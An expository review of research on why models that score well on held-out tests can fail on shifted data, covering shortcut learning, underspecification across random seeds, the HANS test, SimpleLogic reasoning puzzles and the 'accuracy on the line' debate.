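The larger of two models did better on the ordinary test but worse when the subjects of the articles changed. Verma compared the best linear classifier with DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards but larger than a linear classifier. On the random split, DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.999 against 0.991. Verma then trained both models on articles about some subjects and tested them on articles about others. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, fell from nearly 1 to 0.948 for the linear classifier and to 0.871 for DistilBERT. DistilBERT scored below the linear classifier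 on this test in all five training runs. Its F1 on held-out articles from the training subjects was still 0.9995, so the usual test did not reveal the problem.

Verma concludes that the larger model learned the publishers' style more sharply. That may be part of the explanation, but DistilBERT labelled more than three quarters of the real articles in the new test as fake, even though they also came from Reuters. A model that relied only on Reuters style should have recognised them, so DistilBERT had probably also learned something about subject matter, for example that real articles are about US politics. Verma acknowledges that this test changes several things at once.

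The models also did badly on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. All of them scored below the 56.4% achieved by labeling every statement real. The change of format may explain part of the failure, since the statements average 18 words and the articles about 400. But the result provides no evidence that the models had learned anything general about truth. Testing on later articles from the original collection would not have revealed this, because the publishers' styles hardly changed and the scores barely fell.

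### Clean data that covers every problem

All these datasets have flaws that someone could in principle avoid. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens without such flaws. Its dataset, SimpleLogic, consists of logic puzzles that a computer generates and labels, so there are no annotators and no wrong labels.

Each puzzle has some facts, some rules and a query. For example, the facts might be that Alice is kind and quiet, and the rules might be that anyone kind and quiet is wise and that anyone wise is happy. The query "Alice is happy" is then true, and proving it takes two steps. A query that the facts and rules do not prove counts as false. Puzzles have these limits:

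- They use between 5 and 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and the meanings of the adjectives play no role.
- They have at least one fact, and up to four times as many rules as adjectives.
- Each rule has one to three conditions.
- The reasoning depth, roughly the number of steps in the shortest proof, is between 0 and 6.

A simple procedure called forward chaining solves every puzzle. It applies each rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it finds the query or nothing new appears.

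The model was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Zhang and colleagues first chose BERT's parameters by hand to prove that it can represent the right procedure. The first layer converts the puzzle into a convenient format, and each later layer performs one step of forward chaining, so a BERT with n layers can solve every puzzle that needs up to n − 2 steps. The standard version has 12 layers, which is enough for 10 steps, and the hand-built model solved every puzzle. If a trained BERT fails on these puzzles, it isn't because the architecture is too small.

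More than 99.99% of all possible puzzles have the maximum 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so sampling uniformly would give almost no smaller puzzles to train on. Zhang and colleagues instead generated puzzles in two ways. In Rule-Priority, they chose the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, filled in the facts and rules at random, and then worked out whether the query was true. In Label-Priority, they first decided at random which adjectives were true, and then picked facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce every possible puzzle, but with different probabilities.

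For each method, they generated 560,000 puzzles, with equal numbers at each depth, and split them into training, validation and test sets. They also trained a model on a mix of puzzles from both methods and tested it on a slightly altered version of Label-Priority that tends to give a query more alternative proofs. The table shows accuracy in percent by reasoning depth.

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
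|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
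| Both | Altered Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The model trained on Rule-Priority puzzles scored 95.5% on the deepest Rule-Priority puzzles but only 57.3% on the deepest Label-Priority puzzles. Training on both kinds seemed to fix this, but the small alteration lowered accuracy at depth 6 to 55.2%. Forward chaining solves all of these puzzles equally well, so the models had learned something other than forward chaining.

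The in-distribution score of 95.5% already showed that the model wasn't carrying out forward chaining perfectly, since that would score 100%. At least for long proofs, the results on the other puzzles make it very hard to defend what most people would infer from such a score, that the model follows the right procedure and occasionally makes a mistake. On short proofs, the model trained on Rule-Priority did well on both kinds of puzzle, so it may have learned a method that works for a few steps, and guess after that.

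### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

One clue available to BERT was the number of rules. In logic of this kind, adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but can never make old ones unprovable. With the same facts and adjectives, a query is therefore more likely to be true if the puzzle has more rules. In Rule-Priority puzzles, 49.9% of queries were true when there were 38 rules, and 92.7% were true when there were 80. This pattern follows from the logic itself, not from a mistake in constructing the puzzles, and Zhang and colleagues also found it in Label-Priority and uniformly sampled puzzles. Its strength varies with the sampling method, so a model that relies on it does worse when the method changes.

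To see whether BERT was using the number of rules as a clue, they discarded puzzles until about half the puzzles with each number of rules, up to 80, had the answer "true". The original model's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% on ordinary puzzles to 88.3% on these balanced ones. The accuracy of a model trained on balanced puzzles fell less, from 97.0% to 94.4%, which suggests that the original model had been using the number of rules. Balanced training also raised accuracy on the deepest Label-Priority puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the errors remained.

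There are many other clues. More facts make a query more likely to be true, and more conditions per rule make it less likely. Combinations are stronger still, and removing them takes a lot of data:

| Puzzles with | Share of true queries | Puzzles to generate for each one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and an average of about 2.7 adjectives per fact or rule | 97.5% | 20 |
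| The same, and exactly 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

The last column follows from the share of true queries. If 97.5% are true, a balanced set can keep only the 2.5% that are false and an equal number of true ones, which is 5% of the puzzles, or one in 20. These figures are for a single combination of values, and a model might use clues that nobody has thought of. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such clues is computationally infeasible.

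Changing the task can make some of the balancing easier. *RobustLR* (2022), another test of logical reasoning, includes rules with negation, which make it possible to control exactly how many statements in each puzzle are true and how many are false. It handles a third label, "unknown", by generating extra puzzles and discarding the unbalanced ones.

### What training on the steps changes

The BERT result came from a small model that had to answer in one go. A later experiment with the same kind of puzzle came out very differently. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) trained a small 10-layer language model from scratch on Rule-Priority puzzles. In one version, the training examples contained only the puzzle and the answer, while in the other they also contained a reasoning trace, which here meant the written-out intermediate steps of forward chaining.

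With the traces, the model was right on essentially all Rule-Priority puzzles and on 99.9% of Label-Priority puzzles, which it had never trained on. Without the traces, it did much worse on both. The puzzles were smaller than in the original experiment, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules, and new ones were generated throughout training. These differences make the comparison with BERT inexact, but the comparison between the two versions is still fair.

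This is good evidence that neither this type of network nor this way of sampling puzzles made the failure inevitable. Each written step is a much easier problem than the whole puzzle, and the model no longer has to fit all the steps into one pass through its layers. The traces also give the model more information than the answers alone, because many rules produce the right answers on Rule-Priority puzzles but far fewer also produce the right steps. Better data helped here because it showed the intended procedure.

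Learning from answers can even undo a correct solution. György and colleagues describe an experiment by Van den Broeck, one of SimpleLogic's creators, that started with a network whose parameters solved a logic problem exactly. Further training on examples of the same problem could make the network's solution inexact. The usual training objective rewards a network for putting more probability on the right answers in its data, and a change that does this can make its answers to other inputs wrong.

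### Learning to be right on every input

György and colleagues argue that researchers who want reliable deduction should aim for exact learning, an idea from the 1980s that requires a model to be right on every valid input. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss measures how bad an answer is. Exact learning minimises the largest loss on any input:

L*(θ) = sup_x L(x, θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is its expected loss on input x, and "sup" means the largest value over all valid inputs. If a right answer has loss 0 and a wrong one has loss 1, a single input that the model always gets wrong makes L* equal to 1, however rare that input is.

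Requiring a low loss L* on the worst input is the same as requiring a low average loss on every possible distribution of inputs. No distribution has an average loss above L*, because an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, and a distribution that produces only the worst input has an average loss of exactly L*. Good results on a few distributions, or on a few dozen benchmarks, do not guarantee a low L*.

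Learning a rule exactly can take billions of random examples. For instance, the rules "the left number is at least as large as the right" and "the left number is larger than the right" disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 4.3 billion random pairs of 32-bit whole numbers. A learner that never sees an equal pair can't tell which rule produced the labels, even though the training data looks ideal because both rules are simple, both answers are common, and every pair is equally likely.

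György and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound. With n examples, and ε again the probability of the disagreement region, the argument has three steps:

1. The chance that all n examples miss the region is (1 − ε)^n, which is at least 1 − nε. If n is below 1/(2ε), this is more than one half.
2. When they all miss it, the learner returns the same result whichever rule is true, so it is wrong in at least one of the two cases.
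3. The chances of failing under each rule therefore add up to at least one half, so at least one of them is a quarter or more.

For the pairs of numbers, 1/(2ε) is about 2.1 billion examples. But reaching a low average error takes very few examples, because even a model that learns the wrong rule is wrong on only one pair in 4.3 billion.

The bound assumes that the examples are drawn at random and that either rule might be the true one. A program that always returns "at least as large" needs no data if that rule is correct. To get a result for a particular rule, György and colleagues consider learners with certain symmetries. If we swap the two numbers in every pair and flip every label, data from "at least as large" becomes data from "larger". A learner with no built-in preference between input positions or between labels has to treat the two rules alike, so it can't find either one reliably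 without a huge number of examples. Simple neural networks with standard training have these symmetries, and a similar result holds for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

Well-chosen examples can teach a rule far better than random ones. One standard learning method places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the examples on either side. It can learn any linear rule exactly from at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples, where d is the number of input digits. Two 32-bit numbers have 64 digits in total, so 130 examples are enough. But the teacher has to know the rule already to choose them, and a set that works for one learning method may fail for another. György and colleagues expect that a neural network would do very badly with this set.

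One of the objections they answer is that current methods are working, and that fixing one failure after another may bring models close enough to exact. They accept that this could happen, and that newer models often avoid failures reported in earlier ones. But they argue that rare mistakes matter more as people let AI systems act on their own, since some could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to want exactness in some uses, but a weaker reason to want it everywhere, since many useful programs and people are occasionally wrong.

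Another objection is that a learning system can leave the deduction to a conventional program that never makes logical errors. This works when the problem is already in a formal language, as in chess or formal mathematics. A problem in ordinary English has to be translated first, and if the translation is wrong, the program will reason correctly about the wrong problem. In one 2025 system, the translator was right 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46% on others. Translators could improve, but the guarantee against logical errors covers the whole system only if the translation is always right.

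The hardest objection to answer is that nobody could check whether a model had learned exactly. Even for two 32-bit numbers, a full check would mean testing about 18 billion billion pairs. György and colleagues reply that a goal can be worth pursuing even when we can't confirm we've reached it. They suggest searching for inputs that make a model fail and developing mathematical proofs about trained networks, perhaps aided by research into how those networks work inside.

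## How differently can models with the same score behave?

If several rules fit the training data equally well, which one a model learns depends on something else, possibly as arbitrary as the order of the examples. Researchers can measure how much this matters by training the same model many times and comparing the copies.

### Many models, one score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses F* for the set of models that a training procedure could return with close to the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution. The procedure is underspecified if F* contains many different models. A held-out test can show that a model belongs to F*, but it can't distinguish among the members, which may behave very differently on inputs from other distributions.

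One of their examples is a simple epidemic model in which each infectious person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. For example, β = 1.2 with D = 1 and β = 0.25 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 1.5% of the population will be infectious at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 48% with the second.

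Sometimes a shortcut scores higher than the intended rule, which is a different problem from underspecification. In Colored MNIST, colour scored ten points higher than shape, so training for the best score should find colour every time. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had made around lesions they judged cancerous. Those marks may reflect information that isn't otherwise in the image, so a model with the best possible score would have to use them. Retraining the model from a different starting point should reproduce the defect. With underspecification, retraining can produce a different defect each time, and F* may also contain a model that follows the intended rule. Steering the training towards that model need not lower the score.

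To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues use a simple protocol:

1. Train the same model several times on the same data, changing only an arbitrary choice. This is usually the random seed, a number that determines things like the model's initial parameters and the order of the examples.
2. Check that the copies have nearly equal held-out accuracy.
3. Give every copy the same stress tests, which use inputs designed to check a property that the application needs, and measure how far the results spread.

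Researchers also check whether the copies with better held-out scores do better on the stress tests, and whether the differences between copies are larger than chance would produce. If accuracy drops equally across all the copies, that is not evidence of underspecification, because the stress test could be harder. The protocol can miss a lot because it varies only the random seed, which is one of many arbitrary choices in training.

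### Photographs and kidneys

ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs. D'Amour and colleagues used it to train 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned (trained further on ImageNet) 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. The stress tests used the ImageNet test photographs with strong artificial distortions. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

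| Network | Original photographs | Pixelated | Changed contrast | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 (0.1) | 19.7 (2.4) | 9.1 (0.8) | 10.0 (0.7) |
| BiT | 86.2 (0.1) | 55.5 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) | 51.5 (0.8) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on the originals. Copies with slightly better scores on the originals were not detectably better on the distorted versions, so picking the top scorer would not have helped.

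In the medical example, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a common complication in hospital patients, up to 48 hours ahead. They used three network designs, with five random seeds for each. The data came from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The 15 versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, where a higher score means catching more true cases with fewer false alarms.

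Doctors diagnose this injury from blood tests. Most patients have routine tests in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring may have extra ones later. The injury is about equally common at all hours, but among records with the relevant blood test, its frequency is 5 to 6% before noon and about 9% after. The time of a test therefore partly reflects how worried the staff were, and a model that relies on it could make errors in a hospital with a different routine.

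To see how much the models relied on such clues, D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests outside a basic panel. Overall scores fell by only a point or so. But when they moved records from the early morning to the evening, 1,700 of one model's warnings disappeared. A second model, which differed only in its seed, lost 1,663 warnings, and only 646 of these were also lost by the first. The choice between the two models therefore affects which patients might miss a warning, but their scores don't show this.

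A model trained without the time of day scored 36.8, so a good score did not require using it. But the network could still predict the time of day from the rest of the record with 85% accuracy, so removing it explicitly doesn't guarantee that a model stops using that information.

### The HANS test

These stress tests show that copies differ, but not exactly which rules they follow. HANS, a natural language inference test, tests for specific shortcuts. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models assume a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This assumption would lead a model to conclude correctly that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but also to conclude wrongly that "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words, implies it too.

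The shortcut works well on MultiNLI, the models' training data. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not. A model could handle these by also learning to label such pairs as contradictions, without giving up the first shortcut.

HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. It also covers two narrower versions of the shortcut, which apply when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical part of it. The shortcut gives the right answer in half the examples and the wrong one in the other half. McCoy and colleagues avoided implausible sentences and used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in the models' training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary is not a good explanation for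 failure.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models, including BERT, and all four did well on MultiNLI. They were then tested on HANS, which is designed to detect whether models use the shortcut of predicting entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. The models were almost always right when the shortcut worked. When it failed, they mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would give 50%. Accuracy near zero means that a model consistently gave the answer the shortcut predicts, whereas accuracy near 50% could come from guessing.

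### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran the same test on 100 copies of BERT that they had fine-tuned on MultiNLI. The copies all started from the same network, pretrained on a large amount of general text, and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial parameters of the small classifier added on top.

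On the ordinary held-out examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies agreed on 93.1% of the answers. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

On HANS, the copies' results were fairly consistent in five of the six broad categories. They differed enormously in the sixth, where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise and doesn't follow from it. The table gives accuracy in percent for the five kinds of sentence in this category.

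| Kind of sentence | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| With a relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | 0 | 1 | 4 |

People find these swaps very easy. If the doctor visited the lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. One copy got every such example wrong, while another got 66.2% right. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the gap is too large to be sampling error.

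The experiment shows that the held-out score did not determine which rule a copy learned, and neither did the architecture, pretraining or training examples, which were the same for every copy. It does not show that any copy learned the intended rule, since even 66.2% is not far above guessing. It also does not show how common such shortcuts are in today's models, because it used a small model from 2018, one training dataset and a test aimed at a suspected weakness.

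Copies of a model can behave very differently even when they score 99%, which leaves less room for variation than 84%. In a study cited by McCoy and colleagues, Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. The networks consistently scored above 99% on the in-distribution test, but their accuracy on one out-of-distribution test ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%.

Other experiments support the BERT result. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. The held-out scores were again within a point and had almost no correlation with the scores on HANS (0.07). *UNMASK* (2026), which introduces a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that BERT with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MultiNLI, with a spread of 0.2 points. On the HANS examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails, it scored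 9.5%, with a spread of 9.8 points.

### Which rule does training prefer?

All 100 copies got nearly all the passive sentences wrong, whatever their seed, so training seems to favour the shortcut strongly there.

Models often rely on whichever clue is easier to learn. In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023) made pictures by stacking two images. The bottom image, a coat or a dress, was the intended clue. The top image also matched the label perfectly. In one dataset it was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than the clothes, and in another it was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier.

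With the photographs on top, the networks scored 99.1% on held-out pictures and 99.0% after the researchers blanked out the top half, so they had learned to recognise the clothes. With the digits on top, the networks scored higher on held-out pictures (99.95%) but only about chance (50.8%) with the top half blank, so they had not learned to use the clothes.

Murali and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of layers a network needs to settle on an answer, which averaged 2.2 for the digits, 3.9 for the clothes and 6.8 for the photographs. Difficulty depends on the network, so a shortcut for one design may not be a shortcut for another. Networks also do not always rely entirely on the easier clue. When the easy clue was a white patch and the intended clue was a digit, accuracy without the patch averaged 69% and varied widely between runs.

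A network can use a clue that is less reliable than the intended one and no simpler, which ease of learning doesn't explain. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied this with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Suppose an animal's shape always identifies it correctly, while most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand. Two kinds of imbalance in the data can still make the classifier use the background.

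They call one of these a geometric skew. If training goes on long enough, the model tends towards the classifier that separates the two classes by a fixed margin with the smallest overall weights. Separating more examples usually takes larger weights, perhaps because a larger dataset contains more difficult examples. A classifier that uses only shape needs weights large enough to separate all the animals. One that also uses the background can have smaller weights, because the background helps with the majority and shape only has to handle the few cows on sand and camels on grass.

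Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for those few exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the animals. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight w on the background then satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

Here the background is coded as +1 or −1, and the required margin is 1. If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then changes the classifier's output by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify a cow that was correctly classified with a margin of 1. If r is 0.9, w is at most about 0.11, and the background has little effect on the output.

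The other imbalance, a statistical skew, can have an effect even when the smallest-weight classifier ignores the background. At the start of training, every example affects the weights about equally. If the background matches the label in a share p of examples, the first updates change the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 90%. Later updates counteract this, but they get smaller as the loss falls. The background's influence relative to shape shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving the influence that remains after a thousand steps can take until step one million.

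To test this in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built datasets in which an added clue matched the label exactly half the time. They then duplicated the matching examples until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates don't change which examples a classifier has to separate, so the geometry stayed the same. With both digits and photographs, networks trained on the unbalanced data still relied more on the clue than networks trained on the balanced data.

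The proofs cover only linear classifiers on simple tasks, and deep networks can fail for other reasons too. But the proofs show that a model can learn to use a less reliable clue even when the intended clue is perfectly reliable. This matters when we estimate the prior odds that a model uses a shortcut.

### Do larger or pretrained models vary less?

Training a large model many times is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models or from retraining parts of larger ones. In the ImageNet experiment, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary photographs on average, and two copies of the larger, pretrained BiT disagreed on 6.4%. BiT's higher accuracy explains part of this difference, because models that are right more often can disagree on fewer photographs. The spread between copies was smaller for BiT than for ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs, but larger on photographs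 with changed contrast.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 language-model pretraining runs across five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy at each size was mostly consistent, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size, but models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, scoring about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of that disagreement probably comes from guessing, because these models are weak.

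*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities of copies of a model trained with different random seeds. Copies of the larger models became more alike late in training, but copies of the smallest never did. Even copies that agreed well on common words could disagree more on rare words at the end of training than at the beginning, and rare words have little weight in an average over ordinary text.

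Size also helped in an experiment on addition. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly, and the share that did well grew with size. Networks with one layer failed on the 40-digit numbers despite perfect in-distribution accuracy.

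*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that pretraining will solve the problem. It compares models that differ only in their pretraining seed and have final pretraining losses within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning on the same task, their best generalisation scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The models that never generalised fitted the task in distribution as well as those that did. When seven of the models were each fine-tuned 14 times, most generalised consistently well or consistently badly. The 100 copies of BERT all shared one pretraining run, so they may understate how much such models can vary.

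*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a much larger model, with 35 billion parameters, to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more across three random seeds than it did with any change to the data or training method, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. All three copies always reasoned in Greek, even though their accuracy differed.

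## Does in-distribution accuracy not predict accuracy elsewhere?

The 100 copies of BERT had nearly equal held-out scores and very different scores on HANS, a test aimed at one suspected shortcut. But when researchers compare models whose held-out scores vary widely, and test them on ordinary data from another source, the models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too. This is the best objection to the argument so far, because it suggests that a held-out score carries information about inputs the test never sampled.

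### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models. For each pair of data sources, they trained many models on the first source and measured each one's accuracy on held-out examples from both. They then plotted out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, with one point per model. For most pairs, the points lay very close to a straight line.

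The axes use a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. The scale spreads out high accuracies, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors. The lines fit much better this way than on ordinary axes.

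The table shows some of the results. R² is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training source | Out-of-distribution test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a close remake of the original test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
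| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a close remake | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from some camera sites | Photographs from new sites, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same wildlife photographs | Photographs from new sites, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

When CIFAR-10 models were plotted by their accuracy in and out of distribution, old methods such as nearest neighbour fell on the same line as modern networks. Training a network for longer, or on anything from 1% to 80% of the data, only moved it along that line.

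The line differs from the diagonal, where the two accuracies would be equal. Models trained on CIFAR-10 do worse on remakes of the dataset than on the original, while people do about equally well on both. But the size of the drop is predictable, so someone who knows the line can estimate a new model's out-of-distribution accuracy from its ordinary test score.

Many researchers took this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. If one model beat another in distribution by using a shortcut that fails elsewhere, its point should fall below the line. With enough such models, the points would scatter or slope downwards.

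Attempts to build better training methods support the same conclusion. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed to work on data from new sources. Across seven datasets, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of these methods. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) still found no method that had substantially improved on ordinary training. If shortcuts caused most of the errors on these datasets, we would expect methods that discourage shortcuts to do better.

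### When a shift produces a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of the line. Suppose that the examples of two classes form two round clouds in a space with d dimensions, and that a linear classifier separates them. The move to a new source multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread σ by γ, and also pushes the clouds a distance β in opposite directions along some new axis. If z and z′ are the classifier's old and new accuracies on the probit scale, their set-up gives

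z′ = (α/γ)·z + (β/γσ)·cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the push and the direction the classifier uses to tell the classes apart. The first term is a straight line through the origin. The second is the distance from it.

In a high-dimensional space, a random push is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses. With 100,000 dimensions, cos φ lies within 0.009 of zero with 95% probability. If α = γ and β = γσ, a model with 84.1% accuracy then gains or loses at most about 0.2 percentage points. But if the push points directly opposite to the classifier's direction, cos φ is −1 and the accuracy falls to 50%.

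The theory explains the line by assuming that the shift is independent of what the models learned. Reversing a shortcut violates this assumption because it changes the clue the models use. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can fail when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift.

Even a perfect line doesn't show that the models at the top use the intended rule. Suppose that the intended rule has accuracy a on both tests, and that a rule based on a shortcut has accuracy p in distribution and q out of distribution. A model that follows the shortcut on a randomly chosen share w of inputs, and the intended rule on the rest, has

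in-distribution accuracy = a + w(p − a), out-of-distribution accuracy = a + w(q − a).

In Colored MNIST, shape predicted the label correctly 75% of the time and colour 85%. If colour were correct 80% of the time on a second test, a model that shifted from using shape to using colour would improve from 75% to 85% on the first test and from 75% to 80% on the second. Plotting second-test accuracy against first-test accuracy would give a rising line, with a model that ignores shape at the highest point. If colour were correct only 10% of the time on the second test, the line would slope steeply downwards.

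The downward slope requires p > a > q, so the shortcut must be more accurate than the intended rule on one test and less accurate on the other. If the intended rule is more accurate on both, the line rises, however badly the shortcut fails elsewhere. In that case the higher-scoring models do rely less on the shortcut, and the objection is right about them. But the plot looks much the same when the higher-scoring models rely on the shortcut more.

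### Datasets where the line slopes down

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. In Camelyon17, the task is to predict whether a small image of tissue contains a tumour, and the out-of-distribution images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from the new hospital. Those scores vary widely, as they do between training runs of a single model, but they don't show an inverse relationship.

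Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, did find an inverse relationship in the same data. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, the retrained versions with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse at the new hospital, although in-distribution accuracy varied little.

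They then retrained the last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the models in each group to rely on different features. These models covered a much wider range. In some plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell, which suggests that continuing to improve in-distribution accuracy can eventually make a model worse elsewhere.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes disappeared, leaving a vertical strip of points. Researchers in this field also commonly save whichever version of a model has the highest in-distribution accuracy, which discards versions with somewhat lower in-distribution accuracy but better results elsewhere.

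Teney and colleagues also found inverse relationships, some stronger than others, in four of five further datasets, this time with standard networks and well-known training methods. They accept that it is hard to say how common such cases are. The best systems for Camelyon17 beat all of their models on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy by using extra knowledge of the task, so the trade-off is a limit of these models and not of the problem. These results show that we can't assume the two accuracies will rise together on a new dataset, but they don't show that it is unusual for them to do so.

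### Wrong labels can reverse the line

Wrong training labels can change the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy from positive to negative. Sanyal and colleagues found this in Colored MNIST and in satellite images. In their version of the satellite data, the region where an image was taken was a clue to its label, and they added label noise at a rate of 50%. Among more than 400 trained models, those that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy when their in-distribution accuracy was higher. The relationship was positive without wrong labels, and positive but weaker for models that had not fitted all the wrong labels.

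Their explanation is that a model has to give some weight to features unrelated to the task in order to fit a wrong label, because the relevant features point to the right answer. Each of these weights may be too small to matter on familiar data. On data from a new source, many irrelevant features can change at once, and their effects add up.

For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Suppose that the classifier uses k irrelevant features, and take the simplest case, in which each has weight 1. A shift moves each of them against the classifier by γ on average, with random variation of size σ. If C is the largest margin by which the classifier gets any example of the class right, and C is at most γk, the shift makes it misclassify a given example with probability at least

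1 − exp( −k(γ − C/k)² / 2σ² ).

With γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 10, the bound rises from about 12% with 25 irrelevant features to 99.97% with 100. In the paper's linear simulations with wrong labels, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to fit.

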